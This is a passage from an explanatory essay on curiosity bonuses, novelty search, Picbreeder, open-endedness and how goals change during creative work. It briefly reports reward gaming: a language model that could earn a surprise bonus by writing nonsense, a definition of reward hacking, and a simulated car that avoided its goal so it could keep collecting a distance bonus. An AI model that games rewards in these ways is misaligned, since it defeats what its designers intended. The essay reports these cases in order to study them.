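In one of their experiments, an agent chose which of four groups of images to study, where between 0 and 75 per cent of the labels in a group were unpredictable. An agent rewarding itself for prediction error favoured the noisiest group. One using the new measure divided its time almost equally, which was an improvement but still left plenty of time for the noisy groups. In another experiment, all the labels were learnable, and the agent using the new measure favoured whichever group it was improving at fastest,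 but it learned no faster overall than one choosing at random. On four simple navigation tasks, Blad and colleagues replaced prediction error with their measure in Pathak's module, and this restored the exploration that unpredictable observations had disrupted.

Researchers also add curiosity bonuses when training language models. In a common method, a model attempts a mathematics problem and earns a reward if its final answer is right. Models trained this way often settle too early on a few ways of answering. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, first tried rewarding rare responses, but their method for counting responses treated most of them as nearly the same. They then used the model's own surprise at what it had written:

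B = −(1/T) × Σ log π(oₜ | q, earlier tokens)

Here q is the question, T is the length of the response in tokens (words or pieces of words), and π is the probability the model gave to each token oₜ. B is 0.11 if the model gave every token a probability of 0.9, and 0.69 if it gave every token 0.5.

A model could earn this bonus by writing strange nonsense, so Dai and colleagues limit it. The total reward is

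r + ω × min(|r|/κ, αB)

where r is the ordinary reward and α scales the bonus. The limit κ keeps the bonus to a fraction of r, so that surprise can't turn a penalty into a reward. The weight ω can fall during training.

With this bonus, a small language model's average score on four sets of mathematics problems rose from 48.2 to 50.6. The gain depended on reducing the bonus over time. A constant bonus gave no improvement, and the best schedule kept the bonus high early on, then cut it off abruptly. This may be because, as in the lever calculation, exploring is worth most when many pulls remain. The bonus also helped the model stay more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, a difference that disappeared during ordinary training.

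Dai and colleagues tried another bonus, based on how much several estimates of the expected reward differed. With 16 estimates, the average score rose from 46.5 to 48.6. The bonus shrank steadily during training as the responses became more familiar to the model.

A program can check answers to mathematics problems but not most creative work. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) leaves open how to encourage exploration without such checks while avoiding reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by doing something its designers didn't want. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) deals with tasks without such checks and offers two optional bonuses. One favours responses whose representation inside the model differs from those of other responses to the same prompt. The other, for "usefulness", draws on Schmidhuber's theory that learning means finding ways to compress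 experience. Each bonus has a weight of only 0.1, so the main reward still comes from comparing responses in pairs.

### Why the target moves

Hunger comes back after a meal, but according to Baldassarre, curiosity about a particular fact tends to go away for good once the agent has learned it, unless the agent forgets it. A curious agent therefore gets less reward each time it visits the same corridor. Ordinary reinforcement learning estimates how good a place is from earlier visits, but those visits also reduce the curiosity reward left there, so the estimate is out of date.

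This is why no fixed state is best for a curious agent to stay in. In a small, predictable world, no fixed route is best either, because the agent would eventually learn everything along it and get no more reward. Hazan and colleagues' maximum-entropy method also keeps changing the reward, but it does so to bring the agent closer to a fixed division of its time among states.

Ady and colleagues describe several problems that follow. An agent may use up the reward at the edge of the territory it knows, get drawn elsewhere, and never return to explore what lies beyond. The reward also arrives too late, because the agent receives it only after seeing something, when that thing is no longer new. This gives the agent a reason to return to the place it has just seen, when it would do better to move on.

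A fading bonus also gives the agent no reason to check whether a familiar place has changed. Sutton's Dyna-Q+ (1990) solves this with a bonus that grows with the time since the agent's last visit, so its interest in each place returns, much as hunger returns after a meal.

### Whether this is still maximisation

A curious agent needs a reward that takes account of what it knows, just as the agent collecting new rooms needed a list of those it had visited. Lidayan and colleagues use a model called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, which treats the agent's situation as a pair made up of its physical state s and its whole history h. The agent starts with probabilities for the different worlds it might be in and updates them as it gains experience. A fixed function can then assign a reward to each pair, so the function doesn't have to change as the agent learns. The agent never returns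 to the same pair, because its history always grows.

The best policy in this model plans for its own future learning, as the lever calculation does. Lidayan and colleagues divide the value of a situation into two parts:

V(s, h) = [V(s, h) − V(s, h₀)] + V(s, h₀)

V is the reward an ideal agent expects from then on, and h₀ is the history it began with, before it had learned anything. The part in square brackets is the value of information. The rest, called the value of opportunity, is what the agent's physical state would be worth to it if it had learned nothing.

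Suppose the agent has just tried the new lever and has three pulls left. With its original beliefs, it would expect 1.8 from them. If it has found that the lever pays, it expects 3, so the information is worth 1.2. If not, it still expects 1.8 and the information is worth nothing. On average, the information is worth 0.3 × 1.2 = 0.36, or 0.12 for each of the three remaining pulls, as before. The value of information from watching the noisy television is zero, because nothing the agent sees there helps it earn more later. Lidayan and colleagues interpret many curiosity bonuses as rough signals of the value of information, which ordinary learning algorithms don't account for.

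They also identify the bonuses that can never mislead an ideal agent. Let Φ(h) be a number that measures how desirable a history is, for example by how much the agent has learned. At each step the bonus is

F = γΦ(new history) − Φ(old history)

where γ is the discount. Suppose γ is 0.9 and Φ rises from 0 to 1 when the agent learns how a lever works. The agent receives 0.9 at that moment and then loses 0.1 at every later step. Those losses, discounted, also add up to 0.9, so the agent has to pay back the whole bonus. The bonus can still help an imperfect agent by drawing its attention to the lever early, but an ideal agent gains nothing by learning for the sake of the bonus.

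Lidayan and colleagues prove that bonuses of this form, and only these, are guaranteed to leave the best way of learning unchanged in every environment. So a reward that expresses a love of learning for its own sake can't have this form. It has to make the agent give up some other reward to learn, in at least some situations.

Lidayan and colleagues tested two bonuses on an agent with 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. With a bonus based on the number of different levers it had tried, the agent experimented widely and then settled on the rewarding lever. With a bonus for the entropy of its last ten pulls, it kept switching between that lever and the others and collected less reward. They count this as a failure, which it is if the levers matter only for their reward, but not if someone wanted the agent to value variety for its own sake.

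A similar bonus failed in another of their tests, in which a car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. When the car earned a bonus for its distance from the bottom, it learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. It learned to reach the goal when they based the bonus on the furthest distance it had reached so far.

A curious agent can therefore be a maximiser if its reward depends on its history, but it is less clear that the usual rewards describe what an explorer wants. Without discounting, the information an agent gains over its life equals its uncertainty at the start minus its uncertainty at the end. An explorer who wanted only to gain information would then be just as happy to receive a finished chart of the coast as to sail along it. With discounting, she would prefer the chart because she would have the information sooner. Information gain can represent a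 wish to know what the coast is like, but an explorer who turns down the chart must also want something else.

### What such rewards leave out

Ady and colleagues argue that intrinsic rewards miss much of what people mean by curiosity. They are interested in specific curiosity, the desire for a particular piece of information. Their example comes from a Father Brown story by G. K. Chesterton, in which a room is neat and cheerful except for a splash of dark fluid on the wall. A reader can wonder how it got there without knowing the answer, which is that a clergyman threw his soup. Ady and colleagues identify five properties of this kind of curiosity:

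- Directedness: the learner takes steps towards the missing answer. When experimenters put a trivia question beside a lift and said that the answer was in the stairwell, more people took the stairs.
- Cessation when satisfied: curiosity about a question ends as soon as the learner has the answer. Nobody needs to keep rereading the page about the soup.
- Voluntary exposure: people seek out things that will make them curious, such as puzzles and mystery novels, even though it can be frustrating not to know.
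- Transience: curiosity ends when something else takes the learner's attention. People who had failed to solve a puzzle made more effort to get the solution if it was available immediately than if they had to wait a day for the offer.
- Coherent long-term learning: curiosity favours questions connected to what the learner already knows, and so builds up lasting interests.

A bonus for surprise does not represent the questions behind this behaviour. It attracts the agent to the place where something surprised it, but the answer is usually somewhere else. The splash is on one page of the story and the soup is on the next, so a reader who kept returning to the splash would never find out what happened. The bonus also fades gradually over repeated visits, whereas the reader's curiosity stops when she learns about the soup. And the bonus is the same whether or not a new fact connects with anything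 the agent knows.

Ady and colleagues built a simple agent with three of the five properties and put it in a grid where some places made it curious and others could satisfy its curiosity. It learned to seek out the places that made it curious, and then went directly to where it could find the answer. But the designers programmed the hardest part by hand, including how the agent recognised that it didn't know something. So the experiment is evidence that these three properties can work together in reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show that a machine can think of its own questions.

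This account explains how curiosity can be open-ended even though each question has an answer. In Setiya's terms, answering a question is telic, meaning that it aims at an end point, while the reader's fondness for mysteries is atelic because no answer completes it. Most of the open-endedness comes from voluntary exposure, since without it she would have no reason to open another book.

### Getting better at things

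People who paint or climb often want to become good at it, which is different from wanting information. Self-determination theory, an influential psychological account of motivation, holds that people have a basic need for competence. Lintunen and colleagues point out that the theory's texts use "competence" in four senses, and they match each sense with formulas from reinforcement learning.

Effectance is the experience of seeing that one's actions have consequences. A matching reward is

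‖φ(s′) − φ(s)‖ / √N(s′)

which divides the size of the change the agent has caused by the square root of N(s′), the number of times it has reached the resulting state. A change of size 4 earns 4 the first time, 2 the fourth time and 1 the sixteenth time. The original idea of effectance, from 1959, required novelty in this way, but recent texts don't.

Diversity Is All You Need rewards an agent for using a skill that can be identified from the state the agent is in. The reward is log q(g | s′), where g is the skill in use, s′ is the agent's current state, and q is the probability the agent assigns to g given that state. The reward is highest, at 0, when that probability is 1. Simulated bodies trained this way learned to run, hop and flip, although nobody had set these movements as goals.

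Task performance is how well an agent does at a task it has set out to do. A robot can measure it by −‖φ(s′) − φ(g)‖, the negative of its distance from a goal g that it has imagined, so the score rises as the robot gets closer. This measure doesn't account for difficulty, so a robot could score well by choosing goals that are too easy.

The CURIOUS system avoids this by practising where the agent's success rate is changing. It chooses group i out of N groups of goals with probability

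ε/N + (1 − ε) × |LPᵢ| / Σ|LP|

where LP is the recent change in the agent's success rate, and ε reserves some practice for every group. Suppose a robot arm is improving by 0.3 at reaching, getting worse by 0.1 at pushing, and not changing at stacking. If ε is 0.3, it spends 62.5 per cent of its practice on reaching, 27.5 per cent on pushing and 10 per cent on stacking. The formula ignores whether a change is for better or worse, so the robot also returns to skills that it is forgetting.

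Capacity growth is the experience of becoming more skilled or gaining new skills. An early system added a skill whenever the agent saw a notable event, such as a light coming on, and rewarded it according to how unexpected the event was:

1 − P(s′ | s)

P is roughly the probability that the agent would get from s to s′ by using the skill. The agent's designers had to list the notable events themselves.

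Learning progress fits three of the four meanings of competence, since it can identify a good moment to practise a skill, a task of suitable difficulty, or an improvement in ability. Lintunen and colleagues take this as some support for treating competence as a single need, but they find it unclear how some meanings, such as effectance, relate to the rest. They also call for experiments to test how well the formulas describe people.

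The formulas make different predictions about a painter who has stopped improving. She should lose interest if she paints only for learning progress, but she has reason to carry on if she enjoys using a skill she already has or likes seeing her brush leave a mark.

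## Search for novelty without a fixed target

A painter who has stopped improving may still want to make pictures unlike any she has made before. Some computer programs search similarly, keeping whatever is new without comparing it to a target. The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman think people should often search this way too, because aiming at a very ambitious goal can prevent them from reaching it.

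Stanley and Lehman (2015), in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, compare the usual way of pursuing a goal to the children's game of hot and cold, in which a player looks for a hidden object and the others call "hotter" as she gets nearer. They accept that this works for modest goals, such as a manufacturer raising efficiency by 5 per cent, but argue that it tends to fail for ambitious ones because the steps that lead to an ambitious goal usually don't resemble it.

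In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) call a problem deceptive if measuring progress towards the goal leads the search into dead ends. Their example is a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips harder when someone tries to pull her fingers out. To escape, she first has to push them further in, which looks like the opposite of progress. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), they argue that problems become more deceptive as goals become more ambitious. For example, humans look very little like their flatworm ancestors, so breeding flatworms for their resemblance to humans would have selected the wrong worms. They add that evolution, mathematics and art have produced remarkable things without any single final aim.

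Evolution and the history of art each happened only once, so nobody can compare either with a version that had a target. The website Picbreeder made such a comparison possible.

### Breeding pictures

Picbreeder ran from 2008 until about 2016 and let people breed images. A small neural network generated each image by calculating the brightness of each point from its position. A user picked the images she liked from a set of 15, and the program randomly changed the networks behind those images to produce the next 15. She could publish the result, and other users could continue from it. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) uses a dataset of 9,758 published images. Users bred recognisable faces, cars and butterflies, although most images that such networks can produce are meaningless blobs.

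One of the best-known Picbreeder images is a skull, which took 74 generations to evolve. Its ancestors include shapes resembling a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, which users chose because they liked them. In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) used six Picbreeder images as targets for the algorithm that had originally produced them. A program, rather than a person, scored each image by how closely it matched the target. They ran the algorithm 20 times for each target, for up to 30,000 generations of 150 images.

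| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

Each run towards the skull could try 4.5 million images, while the line of images that led to the original contained about 1,100. Even the successful runs produced needlessly complex networks. Their crescents used about 26 connections on average, compared with 7 in the original, because the search had matched the target piece by piece. Woolley and Stanley argue that a better measure of similarity would make the skull even harder to find, since it would penalise the doughnut more for not looking like a skull.

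The comparison is less fair than it looks, because the 1,100 images leave out everything that users bred along lines that led elsewhere, and because nobody had asked for a skull in advance. Users were likely to find something interesting, but if Picbreeder started again from nothing, they would probably never find that skull. Woolley and Stanley anticipate this objection and reply that Picbreeder's real achievement is its steady supply of interesting images. That is a good reply, but it supports only the weaker claim that searching without a target may be best for someone who would be happy with any interesting picture. It doesn't show that such a search would suit a medical researcher who needs a cure for a particular disease.

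One kind of search failed to reproduce the skull, but another does so easily. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), which Lehman and Stanley wrote with Akarsh Kumar and Jeff Clune, reports that gradient descent reproduces it almost exactly. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, repeatedly adjusts all the connections in whichever direction reduces the error. But it needs a finished skull to copy, and an artist or inventor has no finished product to measure her errors against.

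The copy's internal structure also differs. According to *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), the parts of a Picbreeder network often correspond to recognisable features of the image. Networks that learned the same images by gradient descent tend to be disorganised, and small changes to their connections distort the picture incoherently. This difference would matter for breeding new images from the skull, but not for simply reproducing it.

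### How novelty search works

Picbreeder relied on people to decide what to keep. Novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley introduced in 2008, replaces their judgement with a measure of how much each candidate differs from earlier ones. It repeats four steps:

1. Describe each candidate's behaviour as a vector, or list of numbers. For a robot in a maze, this can be the coordinates of the place where it stops.
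2. Calculate its average distance from the k most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier discoveries.
3. Breed the next generation from the candidates with the highest scores.
4. Add a candidate to the archive if its score is above a threshold.

The formula for the score is

ρ(x) = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

where x is the candidate's behaviour and μᵢ is its i-th nearest neighbour.

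Suppose k is 2 and the archive contains robots that stopped 0, 1, 2 and 10 metres along a corridor. A new robot that stops at 1.5 metres is half a metre from each of its two nearest neighbours, so it scores 0.5. One that stops at 6 metres is 4 metres from each of its two nearest neighbours and scores 4, so the algorithm breeds from it. Once that robot is in the archive, the next one to stop at 6 metres scores only 2. If that one also joins the archive, a third scores 0. A curious agent's intrinsic rewards also fade with familiarity, but many of them depend on what the agent has learned. This score depends only on how much a robot's behaviour differs from the behaviours in the archive.

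In the *Abandoning Objectives* experiments, small neural networks controlled simulated robots in two mazes. Both mazes had dead ends near the goal, and in the harder one a robot had to move far from the goal before reaching it. Lehman and Stanley compared three versions of the algorithm that differed only in how they scored robots. One rewarded stopping near the goal, one rewarded novelty, and one gave out scores at random. They also tried the goal-based and novelty-based versions on the harder maze with two outer walls removed.

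| Maze | Novelty | Distance to goal | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, without two outer walls | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tried |

On the medium maze, novelty search tested about 18,000 robots on average before one succeeded, while a search that rewarded nearness to the goal tested about 56,000. On the hard maze, rewarding nearness worked no better than assigning random scores. Robots kept stopping in dead ends, where any small change of route took them further from the goal. Under novelty search, stopping in a dead end scored low once a few robots had already stopped there.

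Lehman and Stanley found a similar pattern with a simulated two-legged robot that had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Over 50 runs of each method, robots from novelty search walked 4.04 metres on average, and robots from a search for distance walked 2.88 metres. A search for distance tends to reward robots that fall a long way forwards, which is a poor start for learning to walk. Novelty search rewards new ways of falling until none are left, and then the easiest way to do something new is to stay upright for longer.

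The earlier result might have depended on the choice of two mazes, so Lehman and Stanley later generated 360 mazes at random and evolved simple programs to steer robots through them. Novelty search solved significantly more of these than a search that rewarded nearness to the goal. But every method did worse as the shortest route became longer, and none reliably solved many mazes where it was more than 80 steps. This is some evidence against a strong reading of their argument, since giving up an ambitious goal didn't make it easy to reach.

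### When novelty is too easy

Novelty search failed in 95 of 100 runs after two of the maze's outer walls were removed. A robot outside the maze can reach a new place just by heading in a slightly different direction, so the algorithm can keep rewarding new behaviour forever without producing a robot that can find its way around walls. This is the same kind of trap as the noisy television, except that the robot's new positions really are new.

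Novelty search can work even when there are very many possible behaviours. Lehman and Stanley tested this by recording each robot's position 200 times along its route, so that 400 numbers described its behaviour instead of two. Novelty search still solved the hard maze consistently, with no significant loss of speed. They attribute this to the evolutionary algorithm, which starts with small networks and gradually adds to them, so that simple behaviours come before chaotic ones. A large space of behaviours is therefore a problem mainly when it contains many easy variations that lead nowhere.

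The description of behaviour also has to separate candidates that differ in useful ways. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the goal, the number of successful runs on the hard maze fell from 39 out of 40 to 11. Two robots on opposite sides of a wall could then count as the same, even if only one was on a promising route.

Novelty search is also bad at refining the solutions it finds. Once it has found a robot that walks, it does not favour a steadier walk unless that happens to be new. Lehman and Stanley suggest using an ordinary optimiser to refine the most promising results. They also cite 2009 experiments by Jean-Baptiste Mouret, in which novelty alone solved the maze fastest, but combining novelty with nearness to the goal found more exact solutions.

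### The best of each kind

Quality-diversity methods search for many different solutions, each good of its kind. The best known is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune introduced in 2015. It divides the possible behaviours or designs into niches and keeps only the best candidate found so far in each.

Suppose a program designs boats that can be short, medium or long, with a shallow, medium or deep keel. Each of the nine combinations is a niche, and the program scores each boat by its speed. It picks a saved boat at random, changes it slightly and finds the new boat's niche. It keeps the new boat if that niche is empty or holds a slower boat. A long, shallow boat that does 6 knots can therefore replace one that does 5, even if a short, deep boat already does 9. A search for speed alone would probably discard the 6-knot boat, although some change to it might lead to one that does 12.

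This is optimisation in an ordinary sense, because the sum of the nine speeds can rise but never fall. The search can end once every niche contains the fastest possible boat of its kind, and the program would need new niches to continue for ever. Earle and colleagues note that earlier work had some success using quality-diversity search to evolve networks towards known Picbreeder images, a task at which pursuing a single objective fails.

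### What makes a system open-ended

A system can keep producing new things forever without their being interesting, as with the robots outside the maze. In 2024, Edward Hughes and colleagues proposed that a system is open-ended, from an observer's point of view, if the things it produces are both novel and learnable.

Let ℓ(t, T) be the error the observer expects to make in predicting product number T after seeing the first t products. The products are novel if, however far ahead the observer looks, some later product is harder still to predict from what she has seen so far:

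for every T > t there is a T′ > T such that ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T)

They are learnable if seeing more of them makes any later product easier to predict:

ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T

Suppose a critic follows a painter's career and tries to predict future pictures. After she has seen ten pictures, her prediction error is 2 for the twentieth and 3 for the thirtieth, because the painter keeps changing. After she has seen twenty, her error for the thirtieth falls to 2.5, because she has begun to learn how the work changes. If both patterns continue, the painter's work is open-ended for this critic. The noisy television is not open-ended, because its later screens are no harder to predict than its earlier ones, and watching more of them doesn't make them easier to predict.

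The definition refers only to products and an observer, so it doesn't cover whether anyone values the activity for itself. A textile firm could meet it by continually producing novel and learnable patterns purely for money. A man who carves the same wooden duck every winter because he loves carving has an open-ended intrinsic goal, but after a few years his ducks no longer meet the definition because they don't surprise anyone.

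### Language models as judges of what is interesting

Researchers have recently started using language models to make the judgements that Picbreeder left to people. Earle and colleagues mention systems in which these models pick out interesting candidates, judge whether two candidates differ meaningfully, or write new variations. In their own system, an AI model that handles both text and images, mostly Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, replaces Picbreeder's users.

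At the start of each session, the model looks at 100 images from a shared archive: 20 with the highest ratings, 20 of the best recent ones, 20 that other sessions have built on most often, 20 of the newest and 20 chosen at random. It then continues from one of these or starts afresh. In each of 20 generations, it chooses parents from 15 images and gives its reasons in a sentence or two. It then publishes one image with a title. After every five new images, a fresh copy of the model rates part of the archive from 1 to 5, and these ratings affect which images later sessions see. The instructions let the model decide what it prefers.

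Earle and colleagues originally let the model choose when to publish, but it tended to publish quickly and end the session, so they fixed each session at 20 generations. Many people used Picbreeder for longer than they needed to get a picture, whereas the model behaved more as if publishing were the task. This could come from its training or from how the instructions described the system.

Earle and colleagues repeated each version six times, with 2,000 sessions per run. They measured how well the images matched the names of 1,824 everyday things, how much the images differed visually, and how much their written descriptions differed. Higher scores are better.

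| Who chose the images | Match to everyday things | Visual variety | Variety of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random choices) | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |
| The model | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| The model, with a quarter of its selections random | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 |
| The model, with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Picbreeder's users | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |

On its own, the model produced more recognisable images than random choice did, but hardly any more variety. Its archives contained dozens of near-copies of the same fox or fishbone. Its steps were also smaller than people's. In one line of images, people went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car, while the model reached a car through a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament. Showing the model its last ten steps made the results worse, and several runs filled up with almost photographic soft-drink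 cans seen from above. The newer Gemini 3 Pro also did worse than its predecessor, because it was more prone to keep perfecting particular images.

Giving the model different personalities helped more than randomness. Earle and colleagues had another model write 1,000 character traits, and each session began with one of them. With only ten traits, the model tended to divide the archive into separate areas, one for each trait. Under one trait, it looked for the dry red of terracotta and published many nearly identical red squares. With 1,000 traits, a session was less likely to find earlier work made under its own trait among the 100 images on offer, so it had to build on something it would not have chosen.

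That version scored slightly higher than people on the variety of descriptions, but between 10 and 20 per cent of its archive consisted of meaningless, mostly grey patterns. The describing model presumably produced many different descriptions of them. As in the maze without walls, the score counted differences that a person would not care about. The weak point of such systems is therefore the judge's measure of what is interesting, and Earle and colleagues suggest asking people to check these measures.

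### Whether novelty is another objective

Novelty search looks like ordinary optimisation with an unusual score, so some critics say that novelty is just another objective. Lehman and Stanley reply that an objective, as their field uses the word, describes where in the space of possibilities the search should go. Novelty favours no particular place, and what counts as novel keeps changing because it depends on what the search has already found. They add that scientific language should make such distinctions easier to draw.

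The critics are right that novelty search is optimisation. Lehman and Stanley themselves write in *Abandoning Objectives* that it "explicitly maximizes novelty". The algorithm scores each candidate and breeds from the best, so the search claim is true of it, though not of the painter reaching for the ochre. The scoring rule is also fixed, since the same candidate always gets the same score when the population and archive are the same. A fixed reward function can express curiosity in a similar way if it takes the agent's history into account. But Lehman and Stanley are right that the algorithm doesn't specify a final product, which is what most people mean by an objective.

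Choosing the most novel candidate at each step is also different from maximising novelty over a whole run. Suppose a search can keep only one candidate at a time. It can move to A, which scores 3 and leads nowhere, or to B, which scores 1 but leads to C, which scores 6. Choosing A gives a total of 3, while choosing B gives 7. Novelty search keeps a whole population, so it is less likely to lose B. But because it doesn't plan ahead, a utility function that added up the novelty of a run would still sometimes predict its choices wrongly.

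Lehman and Stanley's claim that novelty favours no particular place also needs a qualification, since someone has to decide which differences count. They described robots by where they stopped because the task was to reach a certain place. The fall from 39 successes to 11 shows how much can depend on this decision. So the description of behaviour can reflect some knowledge of the goal, even if the goal is not part of the score.

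Picbreeder is harder to classify. Its users had their own tastes and sometimes their own aims, but the site had no overall score to maximise. Describing each user as maximising how much she liked the images would be uninformative unless the description predicted which ones she would choose.

### Finding solutions and valuing the search

Lehman and Stanley counted a maze run as successful when a robot reached the goal. They had to check each robot for this because novelty search would not stop on its own. So the experiments show that searching for novelty can be a good means to something else. *Abandoning Objectives* ends with the advice "To achieve your highest goals, you must be willing to abandon them", which is meant for people who still want to achieve those goals. Such people should switch to a more reliable method if they learn of one. Baldassarre compares a robot's free play to childhood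 and the tasks it performs afterwards to adult life. This play is also meant to be useful later.

Stanley and Lehman make a different kind of claim in their book when they complain that objectives ignore "the value of following a path for its own uniqueness". Maze experiments can neither establish nor refute this, because someone might value an unusual path even if it led to fewer discoveries. The closest evidence comes from Picbreeder's users, who often chose images for their own appeal. Woolley and Stanley report that people who arrived wanting a specific image often found the site frustrating. This shows which attitude suits Picbreeder, but it doesn't show whether breeding pictures is worth doing.

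The experiments weaken one practical objection to open-ended pursuits, that people are wasting their time if they don't know what they are looking for. They also give a working example of a process that maximises a score at every step, even though no result completes it.

Novelty may not be the right score for someone who loves an activity. Lehman and Stanley admit that novelty search could go on for ever producing robots that stop in slightly different parts of a maze, and that people would find the results underwhelming. Some painters also care less about novelty than the algorithm implies. Paul Cézanne painted Mont Sainte-Victoire, a mountain near his home, dozens of times. If novelty were measured by subject, his later pictures of it would score close to zero. They might score highly if it were measured by colour and brushwork, but to choose that measure someone would have to know what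 he was looking for, and he may not have known when he began.

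## Goals that form during play and creative work

Herbert Simon, who introduced satisficing, also thought that a painter can work well without knowing in advance what she is looking for. In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, he compares "designing without final goals" to painting in oils. The painter's current aims lead her to add paint, which changes the pattern on the canvas and gives her new aims. Simon was mainly interested in planning cities and societies, where today's plan becomes the starting point for people who will want other things. He suggested that the function of a goal may be to motivate activity that produces new goals, though he admitted that this sounds paradoxical.

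Suppose a painter sets out at nine in the morning to paint a grey harbour. At eleven she accidentally leaves an orange smear above the masts, and she likes it. By evening she has painted a sunset with no harbour in it. A utility function over canvases that matched her preferences at nine would give the sunset a low score, so it would wrongly predict that she would scrape off the orange. One that matched her preferences in the evening couldn't explain why she spent two hours on the masts. A function over whole histories could rank this day above the alternatives, but nobody could have written it down at nine, because it would have needed an entry for every accident that might interest her.

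The standard repair is to keep a fixed function but have it rank aims instead of canvases. At each moment the painter adopts the aim that scores highest given what is already on the canvas. Suppose the score is how interesting she finds each aim. At nine o'clock the harbour scores 6 and a sunset 3. After the smear, the sunset rises to 9. Subtracting 2 for having to start again leaves 7, which is still higher than 6, so she gives up the harbour for the sunset. She has changed her aim while following the same rule for selecting it. Simon came close to this view, because he thought interest or novelty could guide a search with no final goal.

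If "interesting" only means "whatever she turned to next", this rule, like Shah's recipe, would fit anything she did. "Interesting" has to mean something more definite, such as strong colour contrasts or a picture unlike her last ten.

### When the ranking changes too

In *Aspiration* (2018), the philosopher Agnes Callard describes people whose ranking of aims is changing. One is a student who takes a music appreciation class because she wants to come to love classical music. For now the music bores her, and she may have to promise herself chocolate to stay awake through a symphony. She wants to hear what music lovers hear, and she knows she can't yet. Callard calls this effort to acquire a new value "aspiration".

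Callard sees a dilemma in explaining how anyone could do this rationally. If the new value follows from something the student already valued, she has only found another way to serve an old value. If it doesn't follow, her decision to acquire it looks arbitrary. The repair accepts the first option, since it assumes the student had a higher-level goal all along. Callard rejects both options and thinks the student acts on a "proleptic reason", one that the student knows she only partly understands. The value she will fully appreciate later justifies her effort now.

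If the student wanted only what she can currently say she wants from the class, such as sitting through a concert without yawning and talking about Brahms at dinner, she would accept an offer to have those things instantly and drop the class. Someone who aspires to love music would suspect that she was still missing something. A utility function can assign a high number to "whatever I am missing", but she can't work out that number by comparing the outcome with others, because she doesn't know what she is missing.

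L. A. Paul describes a similar difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences, such as tasting durian for the first time, teach a person something she couldn't have learned any other way. Others change what she cares about, and having a first child can do both. Paul gives the example of a person who is offered the chance to become a vampire. Her friends have all accepted and say they love it, but they are judging by the preferences they have as vampires. She can't imagine that life well enough to assign it a utility, so Paul concludes that she can't choose in the usual way, by comparing how good each life would be for her.

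The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replied that she can treat her ignorance of her own future utilities like any other uncertainty. Suppose the music student thinks she has a 0.4 chance of coming to love music, which would be worth 10, and a 0.6 chance of wasting her evenings, which would be worth −2. The class then has an expected utility of

0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 2 = 2.8

If staying at home is worth 2, she should take the class.

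Former students can help her estimate the 0.4, but the 10 is harder to settle. If it measures what a love of music is worth by her present standards, it may be far too low, because she now finds symphonies dull. If it measures that worth by her future standards, a drug that made her love counting gravel would also deserve a 10. Pettigrew later suggested taking a weighted average of the utilities of a person's past, present and future selves. That gives her a definite answer once she has chosen the weights. But she also needs some idea of which changes in herself would be improvements, and on Callard's account she is still learning that.

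Paul's own solution is that a person can choose a transformative experience to discover what it is like and who she will become. She can already value this higher-level goal today, and it suits an explorer well. But it applies equally to opera, wrestling and vampirism, so it doesn't explain why this student chose a music class.

These arguments damage the repair less than they seem to. The painter with the orange smear isn't acquiring new values. She can see at eleven o'clock that the sunset appeals to her, and a model that assumes a fixed taste for strong colour might have predicted it. The repair has real trouble with changes over years, such as learning to love pictures that once looked ugly. Someone could still model how the painter's taste changes, but that model would no longer use one fixed ranking of aims to explain why she was right to change.

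### Paying children to draw

If people value some activities for their own sake, an obvious way to model this is to add enjoyment to the other benefits they get from those activities. Psychologists had reason to want such a model because, according to *Beyond Reinforcement* (2019), theories based on external reinforcement and bodily drives could not account for play and exploration, which seemed to occur spontaneously.

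In the simplest model, a child's motivation to draw is her enjoyment plus any prize. She should draw more while a prize is on offer, and as much as before once it is gone. Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett tested this in 1973. Structural Learning's *Overjustification Effect* reports that they studied 51 preschool children who had already shown an interest in drawing with felt-tip pens during free play. One group agreed to draw to win a certificate with a gold star and a ribbon. A second group got the same certificate as a surprise after drawing, and a third neither expected nor received anything.

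A week or two later, the teachers put the pens out again with no certificate on offer. The children who had drawn for the certificate spent 8.6 per cent of their free time drawing, compared with 16.7 per cent for those who had received nothing and 18.1 per cent for those who had received a surprise certificate. Judges also gave lower marks to the pictures drawn for the promised certificate.

Children in the surprise group received the same certificate and didn't lose interest, so the difference must come from drawing for the award or from something that went with the promise. This counts against the simple model, in which the prize doesn't change how much a child enjoys drawing. It is still consistent with a model in which a child does whatever she expects to enjoy most, but now expects to enjoy drawing less. Lepper and his colleagues thought that children infer their motives from their own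 behaviour, so a child may conclude that she drew to get the certificate. The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole later suggested that a promised reward can also be a sign that a task is unpleasant, since people don't usually need to be rewarded for doing things they enjoy. A child who reasons in either way can still be maximising expected utility.

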